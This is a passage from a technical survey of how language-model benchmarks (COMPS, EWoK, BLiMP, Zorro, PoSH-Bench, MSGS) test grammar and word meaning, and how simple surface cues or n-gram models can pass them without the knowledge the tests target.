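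GPT-J passes the first two versions and fails the last two. Across all 22 models, average accuracy was 67.1% on the plain sentences about animals, 68.9% with a new word, 59.2% with the distractor first and 47.2% with the distractor in between. The larger left-to-right models did worst in the last condition. GPT-J's accuracy there was about 24%, even on items where it had passed the plain version. A rule that gave the property to whichever new animal came last would score 100% with the distractor first and 0% with it in between. Recency probably influenced these models somewhat, much as the nearest noun does in agreement.

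A correct answer in the new-word set does not show inheritance either. When models got the plain pair wrong, preferring "A penguin can fly" to "A robin can fly", they still chose correctly in 41.3% of the matching pairs about wugs. They could hardly have inferred that a wug can fly from knowing that robins can, since they hadn't shown that knowledge in the plain pair.

Misra and colleagues checked whether the invented words caused the failures, since "wug" comes from a well-known experiment with children that pictured it as a bird. When they repeated the tests with random strings such as "ruhisin", the overall pattern stayed much the same, though about a quarter of the individual choices in the distractor sets changed. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) addresses the related problem that an invented name can resemble a real word, as "cokol" resembles the Czech word for falcon. It puts the same invented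 verb after the name in both versions and compares only the adverbs that follow, matched for length in tokens.

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 90% on a sample of the wug pairs but below 50% with the distractor in between. Later versions trained on code and human demonstrations did no better overall. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Misra and colleagues did not test people, who might also find the distractors confusing.

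More recent work uses COMPS mainly for small models. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, trained masked models on about 10 million words. Some started with word representations computed from pictures of what the words name, and the others started with random ones. The pictures raised accuracy by 1.4 points on plain COMPS pairs and by 3.7 points on the wug pairs, but made almost no difference with distractors. The added information about objects apparently did not help the models keep track of which new animal was which.

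Bylinina's follow-up test shows that a preference for certain nouns can look like knowledge. It compares "A cucumber is green" with "A dune is green", and also compares a true sentence about dunes with the same sentence about cucumbers. In one training run, the models with picture-based representations gained 5.1 points when the correct noun's representation had started from pictures, but lost 4.9 points when the wrong noun's had, because they preferred sentences with those nouns. Counting both directions equally cancels this preference, and an overall advantage of 2 to 3 points remained. Bylinina also ran the test on untrained models, which scored between 49% and 51%, as expected if the wording contains no clues to the answer.

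### EWoK crosses contexts with targets

In EWoK, each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target fits only one of the contexts:

| Context | The piano is right of Ali. | The piano is left of Ali. |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | fits | does not fit |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | does not fit | fits |

Ivanova and colleagues compare the probabilities within each column. The model earns half a point if "The piano is right of Ali" is more probable after Ali turns left than after Ali turns right, and half a point if the reverse holds for the other target. A target's frequency or its plausibility on its own cannot raise the score, so a model that ignored the contexts would score 50%.

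Context and target can still be linked by word association. In another item, someone is polite or rude to another person, and the targets are "respecting" and "insulting". Matching words by association gives the right answer here, but in the piano item, matching "left" with "left" gives the wrong one. Ivanova and colleagues tested association alone with a baseline that ignores word order. It represents each word as a list of numbers, adds the lists together and picks the context most similar to the target. It scored only 39%. Yet language models tended to do better on the parts of the test where this baseline did better, while people did not. Word associations therefore affect the models' scores, even though they can't solve the test.

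The first version has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social relations to the properties of materials. In 2024, the best of 20 open models scored 80%, and people scored 95%. The models averaged 86% on social interactions but 62% on spatial relations. Replacing the names and objects in the same templates changed some models' scores by 7 points, although these details should not affect the answers. People also made errors; for example, many accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of him once he turns around.

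Models trained on as little text as a child hears score little better than chance on EWoK. Michael Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report a best score of 58.4%, with most entries near 50%. Many entrants had first reported 60% to 70%, but an error in the evaluation software had inflated their scores. When two texts received equal probabilities, the software always picked the same option instead of choosing at random. Small models trained on dialogue were still near chance in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025). In Bylinina's 2026 experiments, the pictures sometimes raised EWoK scores and sometimes lowered them, depending on the random starting point of training.

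Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, control for plausibility in another way. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that lifting the tiny rock is easier. A model might favour that conclusion anyway, because tiny rocks are generally easier to lift. They therefore compare how strongly the model prefers "easier" to "harder" after this sentence and after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which doesn't imply it. The model passes only if "let alone" strengthens the preference. Other items swap the rocks, which makes the implied conclusion false in the real world, and balance the frequencies of the two words.

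Some models with fewer than 400 million parameters passed these tests, but every model trained on a human-scale amount of text failed. During training, models learned where "let alone" can occur before they learned what it implies. Their progress in learning where it can occur resembled their progress on BLiMP, and their progress in learning what it implies resembled their progress on EWoK.

### Verb meaning in child-directed speech

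Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, seem to find the opposite order. They trained small models on four kinds of English text: speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia, and the written part of the British National Corpus (books, periodicals and other texts). Each model saw 10 million tokens. To test the models, they took sentences the models had not seen and replaced the main verb with another of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. For example, "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" became "You can try out here by me on the other stool". This produced 140,000 pairs for each kind of text.

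Because the original and replacement verbs are matched for frequency, a model can't pass just by preferring common verbs. Models trained on speech to children chose the original verb in 92.9% of pairs. After one pass through the training text, they already scored near 80% on this test but below 60% on subject-verb agreement. Padovani and colleagues describe this as learning meaning before grammar. But the two tests differ in difficulty, and a random replacement verb can be wrong in several ways. For example, "try" is odd next to "stool" and, unlike "sit", it also doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence.

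Padovani and colleagues also trained models on altered text to see which information they needed. In one version they shuffled the words within each sentence, and in another they kept the order but replaced many of the words around the main verb with others of the same type. Shuffling harmed verb learning more for all four kinds of text, so they conclude that verb learning depends more on syntax than on which words occur together. But the replacement changed only about 10% of the words in speech to children, whereas shuffling disrupted whole sentences, so shuffling was a much stronger alteration.

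When the words in the speech to children were shuffled before training, the model's accuracy fell by 13 points to about 80%, so most of its success did not require word order. The model could have learned which words tend to appear in the same sentence as "sit" and chosen the verb on that basis. Shuffling lowered accuracy about as much for models trained on adult conversation, and somewhat more for those trained on written text. Any advantage of speech to children therefore seems to be shared by conversation in general.

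Finally, Padovani and colleagues checked whether the scores were a by-product of how they had made the pairs. If the replacement left a general trace, such as clumsy wording, a model trained on any of the texts could detect it. They tested models on pairs made from the other texts, and accuracy was high only when the training and test texts were of the same kind, which makes a general trace unlikely. They take this as evidence that the models had learned how verbs behave in their own kind of text. It is weaker evidence that the models had learned what the verbs mean, because "sit" means much the same in a conversation as in a book. Differences in vocabulary and style could account for some of the drop in accuracy on other kinds of text, but a model that relied on familiar word combinations would also show this drop.

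## How much of these tests can be solved without grammar

A program that only counts which words occur side by side can pass some tests of grammar. One well-studied case is English yes/no questions. To turn "The lady who is there is eating" into a question, speakers move the "is" of the main clause to the front, which gives "Is the lady who is there eating?" Moving the first "is" instead gives the ungrammatical "Is the lady who there is eating?" Children learn to form such questions correctly although they almost never hear them. Noam Chomsky and many linguists after him concluded that some knowledge of grammar must be inborn, because what children hear is not enough to rule out moving the first "is". Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

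In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, Reali and Christiansen challenged the argument with a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the single word before it. They trained it on about 10,700 utterances that adults spoke to toddlers. None of these was a question of the relevant kind, yet the model chose the grammatical question in 96 of 100 pairs.

### Two words that decide the answer

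Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87 correct choices out of 100, and looked for the cause. The model estimates how likely word w₂ is after word w₁ by averaging two quantities:

½ × count(w₁ w₂) / count(w₁) + ½ × count(w₂) / N

The first quantity is how often w₂ follows w₁ in the training text, and the second is how common w₂ is among all N words. If w₂ never follows w₁, only the second is left.

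Consider "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" They differ in only three word pairs each. These are the model's estimates, multiplied by 100,000:

| Grammatical | | Ungrammatical | |
|---|---|---|---|
| who is | 134.84 | who crying | 0.04 |
| is crying | 0.04 | crying is | 7.18 |
| crying hurt | 0.03 | is hurt | 0.03 |

The word pairs "is crying" and "who crying" never occurred in the training text. Both end in "crying", so they get the same estimated probability and cancel out when the two questions are compared. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel in the same way. The only remaining difference is between "who is" and "crying is", which makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable.

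Every grammatical question in the test contained "who is" or "that is". Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 correct choices to these two phrases. The training text contained them 35 times, but never in a relative clause like "who is crying". The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words for other purposes, as in the training sentences "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose".

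Kam and colleagues then removed this coincidence by relabelling "who" and "that" wherever they introduced a relative clause, as if English, like Finnish and Hebrew, had separate words for this. The model now chose correctly in only 18 of 100 pairs and gave equal scores in 46. It also did badly on questions without a fixed marker phrase. It was right on 35% of pairs like "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?", 49% of pairs like "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" and 32.5% of a set of Dutch questions. A learner who had the rule about the main clause would get all of these right.

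This is a general risk with templates. If a template puts the same common phrase into every acceptable sentence, a model can pick the right sentence from that phrase alone, and generating thousands more pairs from the template does not remove the cue.

### Word counts and hand-written rules

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar weaknesses in BLiMP and Zorro. Huebner and colleagues (2021) built Zorro to test BabyBERTa, a small masked model trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. Zorro has 23 BLiMP-style paradigms, with a vocabulary simple enough for models trained on such speech.

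For comparison, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same text as BabyBERTa. A 5-gram model predicts each item from the four before it. One model used words, and the other used only part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". They also wrote a simple rule for each paradigm that looks only at the string. These are the average percentages of correct choices:

| | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, tags | Either 5-gram right | Hand-written rules |
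|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.91 | 63.44 | 57.59 | 83.43 | 93.97 |
| BLiMP | 60.72 | 50.72 | 37.93 | 68.32 | 84.35 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and 23 of BLiMP's 67. The "either" column counts a pair as correct if at least one of the two models got it right. Two models guessing at random would reach 75% this way, so the scores in that column are less impressive than they look. The word model was no better than chance on BLiMP as a whole, so the local word patterns in a few million words of child-directed speech do not solve most of it.

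The hand-written rules did much better. Here are five of them, with the sentence each one chooses:

| Contrast | Choose the sentence that ... |
|---|---|
| BLiMP: "has clearly tipped over" / "has ever tipped over" | does not contain "ever" |
| BLiMP: "Lori helped him" / "Lori helped himself" | is shorter |
| BLiMP: "Which bikes is John fixing?" / "Which is John fixing bikes?" | has no auxiliary such as "is" as its second word |
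| Zorro: a question word moved out of an adjunct, such as an "after" phrase | has "the" as its third-last word |
| Zorro: quantifiers such as "more" and "fewer" | contains "more" or "fewer" |

The rule about the second word was right on at least 97% of the pairs in its paradigm, and the other four rules were right on every pair. On average, the rules for BLiMP scored higher than GPT-2's 81.5% in 2019 and came within about 4 points of individual human agreement.

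However, that comparison gives the rules an advantage, because people wrote them after seeing which sentences were labelled acceptable, and each rule applies only to its own paradigm or a few similar ones. "Avoid 'ever'" does not help to choose between "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". "Choose the shorter sentence" solves some binding pairs, but others require the longer one. A language model is not given the labels, and it has to use the same probabilities for all 67 paradigms. The rules therefore do not show that a model could reach 84% with such shortcuts, but they do show that for many paradigms a high score alone is not enough to exclude a shortcut.

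Vázquez Martínez and colleagues consider Zorro a much weaker test than BLiMP. One of their arguments mistakenly gives BabyBERTa's Zorro score, 78.91%, as the word model's, and compares it with the roughly 61% that a 5-gram model trained on billions of words of news scored on BLiMP. The word model scored 63.44% on Zorro, which is hardly higher than 61%. The rules are better evidence that Zorro is weaker, since they were perfect on 14 of its 23 paradigms. Zorro's sentences are also simpler and less varied than BLiMP's.

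### Agreeing with the first noun

Some of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement tests rule out one shortcut but still allow another. In four of the six agreement paradigms, the verb comes right after its subject, so a model could choose the verb from the word before it. The other two put a distracting noun in between, so the rule "agree with the nearest noun" fails. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that the subject is the first noun in the sentence in all six. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would therefore get all six right without any information about phrases or subjects.

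To separate this rule from real agreement, a test needs sentences in which another noun comes before the subject:

| Beginning of the sentence | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The guard's keys | are | are | is |
| The guard's keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |

BLiMP's distractor paradigms contain sentences like the one in the first row. The subject rule conflicts with both shortcuts at once only in sentences like the one in the last row.

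Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argued this point from the templates and did not test the first-noun rule, which requires knowing which words are nouns. They did test cruder string rules on BLiMP's agreement paradigms, such as checking whether an odd number of words end in "s". Those rules scored roughly 50% to 73%.

BabyBERTa had not learned to make the verb agree with the first noun. It scored 29.0% and 35.6% on the two distractor paradigms, where that rule would be right nearly every time. Scores so far below chance suggest that the distracting noun often determined its choice. When larger models do well on these paradigms, their BLiMP scores do not show whether they match the verb to the subject or to the first noun.

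### Sentences written by linguists

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend testing models on sentences linguists wrote by hand. Their LI-Adger set combines 300 sentence types from *Linguistic Inquiry* with 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. A typical contrast is "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". Each type comes in eight plausible versions with different words, and many native speakers have rated them. Because the ratings are on a scale, researchers can compare sentences across pairs as well as within them.

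They formed 2,391 minimal pairs from these sentences. The gap between the neural models and people was larger than it is on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, matched the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR, the correction for length and word frequency. It came close to a version of RoBERTa trained on 10 million words.

The comparison was uneven because the trigram model had learned from 100 million words, about 20 times as much text as the BabyBERTa trained on speech to children, and the neural models' scores were not corrected for frequency. The result shows that local word patterns help even on carefully written pairs, but BabyBERTa may also have learned more than these patterns.

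The eight versions of each sentence also test consistency, because a judgment that reflects structure should change little when only the words change. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues put all scores on a common scale and measured how much they varied within each set of eight. The standard deviation was 0.288 for people and between 0.451 and 0.554 for the neural models. For the trigram model, the simplest one, it was 0.599 with SLOR but 0.331 with plain log-probabilities. The second figure is closer to the human one than any neural model's, so consistency is not a reliable sign of grammar either.

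### What a model's success proves

How good these tests are matters most to researchers who use small models to study how children learn. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue that a model's success is more informative than its failure. They imagine an experiment on sentences with several layers of clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". It tests whether a learner has to hear such sentences to know that "lives" is right and "live" is wrong. The experimenter removes all of them from the training text and then tests the model.

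If the model succeeds and has no other advantage over a child, a child should not need those sentences either. If it fails, the cause may be something else that children have and the model lacks, such as seeing what people are talking about. Taking advantages away from a model is much easier than giving it everything a child has, so in practice successes support firmer conclusions. Warstadt and Bowman add that a success can show that children do not need a piece of inborn knowledge, but not that they lack it.

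Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this reasoning assumes the test is valid. Success is informative only if the model could not have passed in some other way. They note that, on LI-Adger, the same argument would make the trigram model as good a model of child language learning as BabyBERTa. Their objection leaves most of Warstadt and Bowman's logic intact, since a rule that a model has learned from limited text is learnable from such text. But the critics doubt that passing a minimal-pair test establishes that the model has learned the rule.

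The argument also requires that the model have no unfair advantage, which limiting the number of training words does not guarantee. Bazin and colleagues note that most models go through their training text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. ELC-BERT, the winner of the first BabyLM contest, went through its 100 million words more than 450 times. The organisers argued that people can also return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues say the organisers gave no evidence for this. Since the third contest, the rules have allowed at most ten passes.

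In their report on the first contest, Warstadt and colleagues accept that BLiMP may not measure human-level competence accurately. But they maintain that the high scores reflect "genuine grammatical generalizations", because BLiMP imitates the tests that linguists and cognitive scientists use to study people. This is a weak answer to the objection about shortcuts, because a test in that format can still put the subject first in every sentence. The hand-written rules also score about the same as ELC-BERT, which gets 85%.

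A better defence is that even if a simple rule solves a test, a model may not be using it. In two of BLiMP's paradigms, for example, choosing the sentence without "ever" gives the right answer every time, yet BabyBERTa scored only 27.0% and 20.3% because it usually preferred the sentence with "ever". Finding out what a successful model does use requires evidence from inside the model.

### Units that different kinds of agreement share

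Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for such evidence in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each BLiMP paradigm, they recorded every unit's activation at the end of each sentence and compared its size between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They kept the 1% of units with the largest difference, as measured by a statistical test.

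These units were fairly consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search on each half of a paradigm's 1,000 pairs, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with about 1% expected by chance. They then zeroed the units found with one half and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop ranged from 20.91 points for Gemma to 0.76 for DeepSeek, so the method did not find units that mattered much in every model.

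BLiMP tests three kinds of agreement: between subject and verb ("casseroles disgust"), between determiner and noun ("those chairs"), and between a word like "himself" and the noun it refers to. On average, paradigms testing different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with paradigms that did not test agreement. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if a model solved each paradigm with its own string rule. It suggests that the models treat matching words for number or gender as partly one task.

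That conclusion has two limitations. In a control experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs so that only the meaning of a sentence changed. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units, not far below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word. The researchers also turned off the units selected for each paradigm, but they tested only that paradigm and did not check whether turning off the shared units would reduce performance on all three kinds of agreement.

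In Russian and Chinese, which they tested only with Gemma, several kinds of agreement again shared units. Russian and English agreement paradigms shared 10.0% of their units, while Chinese and English ones shared 2.2%. The Chinese tests concern pronouns and the classifiers that link numbers to nouns, so they resemble English agreement less. Across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar grammars shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

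A cue such as an English final "s" cannot explain units that also respond to Russian agreement, but a more general shortcut could. For example, a model that matched verbs to the first noun in the sentence, whatever the language, would also use the same units for many sentences.

### Moving a sentence's structure into another sentence

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) intervened more precisely. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object such as "him". Fillers and gaps also occur in constructions that look quite different, such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

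Boguraev and colleagues ran both kinds of sentence through the Pythia models, a series of open language models. At a given word and layer, the sentence with a filler produces a list of numbers s, and the one without produces a list b. They changed b as follows:

b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here a is a direction in the space of these lists, and s·a measures how far s extends in that direction. The formula replaces b's component in that direction with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a until this replacement made the model expect a full stop after "I know that the man liked", as if the sentence had contained "who" instead of "that".

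They then applied the same direction to other constructions, and the effect carried over among seven constructions in total. If the model had relied on a separate cue for each one, such as the word "who", a direction learned from one should have had no effect on another. In sentences with one clause, the effect was significantly stronger at every word position than in two control tasks. The first was subject-verb agreement. The second used pairs of verbs such as "ran" and "liked", where the expected next words were also a full stop and "him". The weaker effect in this second task makes it unlikely that the direction simply made a full stop more probable.

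The shared mechanism was not completely general. It transferred better between two sentences when their fillers were both people ("who") or both things ("what") than when they differed, although the structure is the same. It did not seem to transfer between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) also notes that transfer was stronger from frequent constructions, such as wh-questions, to rare ones than in the other direction. These models seem to have learned something that is more abstract than a cue tied to one word but that still depends on particular words and sentence types.

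### A common test for cases that children rarely hear

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem Kam and colleagues had studied, with more constructions and better controls. Their PoSH-Bench has nine sets of 500 hand-checked pairs. The sets cover four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for inborn grammar: yes/no questions, islands, binding, and the contraction "wanna". English speakers can contract "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", because "who" is the subject of "laugh".

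Yang and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on text resembling what children hear and read. In one version, they removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules being tested. GPT-5.4, which they tested for reference, scored above 90% on all nine sets, so the intended answers are clear to a strong model. These are the percentages for the models trained without direct evidence:

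| | Transformer, 10 million words | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | 5-gram, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 58.3 | 72.2 | 61.4 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 60.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 45.3 | 65.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 77.4 | 84.9 | 74.6 |

All of the transformers' scores are significantly above chance, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence alone. But the 5-gram models outperformed the transformers on yes/no questions at both sizes, and did almost as well on "wanna" at 10 million words. For these phenomena, as in the bigram experiments, a score slightly above 50% is weak evidence that a model has learned structure.

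The results for islands and binding are stronger evidence, because the 5-gram models did clearly worse on both and fell below chance on binding. But a model could still solve the binding sentences by matching the pronoun to the nearest noun. This works for both types in the test, "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

Putting the direct evidence back did not consistently help. Yang and colleagues also gave transformers a preference for nested structure or for nearby words, which improved their grammar in general but not consistently on these phenomena. Training on more text helped overall, though children seem to learn most of the four phenomena from less.

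### Rare and unknown words

A model can also fail a grammar test because it has hardly seen the words in it. Zorro's simple vocabulary is one way to prevent this. For the first BabyLM contest, Warstadt and colleagues instead removed every test example that contained a word occurring less than twice in the 10-million-word training text. For PoSH-Bench, Yang and colleagues used only words among the 3,000 most frequent in both their child-oriented text and Wikipedia, so they could compare models trained on either.

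Matching vocabulary in this way does not make every word equally common in the training text. Only about one sentence in 9,000 in Yang and colleagues' Wikipedia text contained "wanna". A transformer trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 25.6% on the "wanna" pairs, compared with 77.7% for the one trained on child-oriented text. The original GPT-2, trained on far more text, most of it written rather than spoken language, scored 43.6%. They suggest that such models fall back on which question words usually occur with which verbs.

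Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, measured the effect of familiarity by sorting existing pairs, including many from BLiMP and Zorro, by how often their content words occur in a model's training text. They also gave the models a memory of that text. At each word, the program looked up the 16 most similar passages and let the words that had followed them contribute a quarter of the prediction. These are the percentages for the largest version of GPT-2:

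| | Frequent words | Rare words | Rare words, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 96 | 71 | 83 |
| Wh-questions | 93 | 69 | 74 |
| Relative clauses | 89 | 41 | 70 |

The gaps are far larger than the 1.5-point average in *FreqBLiMP*, and the difference in method could explain much of this. White and Arase changed only the words, whereas Liu and Kim sorted existing pairs into two groups, which may differ in more than frequency. Zorro has simpler sentences as well as more common words, so its pairs probably make up a larger share of the frequent group. Part of the apparent effect of rare words may therefore come from harder sentences.

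The results with memory do not depend on that comparison, because they come from testing the same pairs with and without the look-up. Passages with the same grammatical structure as the test sentence helped most with rare words, even when the program chose among them at random. Looking up passages by word meaning alone mostly did not help or made results worse. On relative clauses with rare words, the memory raised accuracy from below chance to 70%, using only text on which the model had already trained. Some failures on rare words therefore occur because the model makes poor use of its training text, not because that text lacks relevant examples.

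## How MSGS sets a linguistic rule against a surface cue

Minimal-pair scores rarely show which rule a model used. Warstadt and colleagues examine this more directly with MSGS (pronounced "messages"). They fine-tune a model on data that fits both a linguistic rule and a surface rule, then test it on sentences where the two rules give opposite answers.

### Detecting a feature and preferring it

A classifier could follow the surface rule because it can't detect the linguistic feature, which leaves it only one rule to learn, or because it detects both features but relies on the surface one. Its behaviour shows a preference only in the second case.

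*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of the second case. After fine-tuning on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, the first sentence did imply the second in 90% of pairs with such overlap. Yet researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so the network contained the information needed to reject the inference, but the classifier didn't use it.

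MSGS follows a design that Warstadt and colleagues credit to Wilson's 2006 study of phonology, the sound patterns of language. Warstadt and Bowman (2020) had already applied the design to BERT in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, using training sentences that fitted both a rule about structure and a rule about word order. In three of their four tasks, the label marked whether a sentence was acceptable. BERT may already have learned that distinction in pretraining, so it could have succeeded by applying an old rule instead of choosing between two new ones. Their fourth task avoided this problem by using an arbitrary label, whether the verb in a subordinate clause was in the past tense. The labels in MSGS are all arbitrary. For example, no rule of English puts sentences with adjectives in one class and sentences without them in another, so the classifier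 has to work out the rule from the examples.

### Nine features and 29 tasks

MSGS has four linguistic features and five surface features. The example sentences here are simplified inventions, and most real items are longer.

| Feature | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic** | | | |
| Morphology | Is there an irregular past-tense verb? | The nurses sang. | The nurses smile. |
| Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? | Maria was brave. | Maria was mayor. |
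| Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | Maria is eager to leave. | Maria is likely to leave. |
| Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Dogs that chase cars are barking. | Dogs that are chasing cars bark. |
| **Surface** | | | |
| Absolute position | Is "the" the first word? | The nurse found a coin. | A nurse found a coin. |
| Length | Is the sentence longer than a set number of words? | The nurse found a coin. | The nurse slept. |
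| Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? | That nurse found the coin. | That nurse found a coin. |
| Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | The nurse found a coin. | A nurse found the coin. |
| Orthography | Is it in title case? | The Nurse Found a Coin. | The nurse found a coin. |

To detect the surface features, a model needs to recognise "the" and "a", the order and number of the words, and capital letters. Recognising capitals is not trivial for RoBERTa, the masked model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, because it receives tokens rather than letters. It has to learn from pretraining that "Nurse" is "nurse" with a capital.

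Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 4 × 5 = 20 ambiguous tasks, with 50,000 sentences each. Four of them might look like this:

| Task | Labelled 1 in training | Labelled 0 in training | Test: linguistic feature only | Test: surface feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular past, title case | The Nurses Sang | The nurses smile | The pilots wept | The Pilots Laugh |
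| Adjective, first word "the" | The woman was brave | A woman was mayor | A man was tall | The man was treasurer |
| Control, length | Maria is eager to leave if Tom sings | Maria is likely to leave | Ben is keen to stay | Ben is certain to stay when Ruth calls |
| Main verb in "-ing", "the" before "a" | The dog that chased a car is barking | A dog that is chasing the car barked | A girl who read the book is smiling | The girl who is reading a book smiled |

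In the third task, the program lengthens a sentence by adding a subordinate clause, such as "if Tom sings". The cut-off for a long sentence differs between tasks because some linguistic features need longer sentences than others.

Each of the nine features also has a control task with 30,000 sentences, in which the label depends only on that feature. These tasks check that a model can detect a feature before other tasks test whether it relies on that feature over another.

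### Control and raising

"Maria is eager to leave" and "Maria is likely to leave" have the same word order, and in both Maria is the one who would leave. But "eager" describes Maria, who wants to leave, while "likely" describes the possible event of her leaving. Linguists call "eager" a control predicate, a use of "control" unrelated to control tasks. They call "likely" a raising predicate because, in some theories, its subject starts in the lower clause with "leave" and then moves up.

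Abeillé (2024), in *Control and raising*, gives several tests for telling control from raising. One uses the "it" of weather sentences, which doesn't refer to anything and so can't want anything. "It is likely to snow" is fine, but "It is eager to snow" is not. The same test separates "seem" from "want", and it also works for objects, since one can expect it to snow but can't persuade it to. Another test uses idioms. "The shoe seems to be on the other foot" can mean that two people's positions have reversed, but with "wants" in place of "seems" the sentence can only be about a shoe.

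The control and raising predicates in MSGS include adjectives like "eager" and "likely", verbs like "want" and "seem", and verbs that take an object, like "persuade" and "expect". Word order and word endings don't distinguish the two kinds, so a model has to learn the difference from how each predicate is used in text.

It is debatable whether this feature is syntactic. Some theories give the two kinds of sentence different structures, but in the theory Abeillé presents, the difference is mainly in meaning. A model that passes this control task may therefore have learned that "eager" describes a state of mind and "likely" does not, without representing any difference in structure.

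### One set of eight sentences

For the ambiguous tasks, the program generates sentences in sets of eight, one for each combination of linguistic feature, surface feature and template group, each of which has two values. One template group supplies the training sentences and the other the test sentences. The following invented set is modelled on the task that opposes "Is the main verb in the '-ing' form?" to "Does the sentence contain 'the'?"

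| Role | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | Two girls were regretting that a boy who told jokes broke the lamp. |
| Training | 0 | 0 | Two girls regretted that a boy who told jokes was breaking this lamp. |
| Inoculation | 1 | 0 | Two girls were regretting that a boy who told jokes broke this lamp. |
| Inoculation | 0 | 1 | Two girls regretted that a boy who told jokes was breaking the lamp. |
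| Test | 1 | 0 | Some rumours that those farmers sold this barn were worrying many teachers. |
| Test | 0 | 1 | Some rumours that those farmers were selling the barn had worried many teachers. |
| Auxiliary | 1 | 1 | Some rumours that those farmers sold the barn were worrying many teachers. |
| Auxiliary | 0 | 0 | Some rumours that those farmers were selling this barn had worried many teachers. |

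Every sentence contains exactly one word ending in "-ing", so searching for that ending is no help.

In the ambiguous training sentences, the linguistic feature and the surface feature always agree. These sentences make up the whole training set in the basic experiment and at least 99% of it in the inoculation experiments. The rest are inoculation sentences, which use the same templates but have conflicting features. Warstadt and colleagues label them by the linguistic rule.

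The test sentences also have conflicting features but come from the other templates. A classifier that labels the first test sentence 1 and the second 0 has followed the main verb, and one that gives the opposite labels has followed "the". The Matthews correlation scores these labels from 1, for always following the linguistic rule, to −1, for always following the surface rule.

The auxiliary sentences help distinguish between two possible causes of a score near zero. Suppose one classifier classifies by the main verb in half of the test sentences and by "the" in the other half. A second has learned something that works only in the training templates, and does no better than chance in new ones. Both score about zero on the test. In the auxiliary sentences the two features agree, so the first classifier is always right and the second is right about half the time.

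Auxiliary sentences can also expose a third rule. In the two training sentences, a classifier could ask whether the first verb is in the "-ing" form. These are the labels that each rule would give to the sentences about the barn:

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | First verb in "-ing" |
|---|---|---|---|
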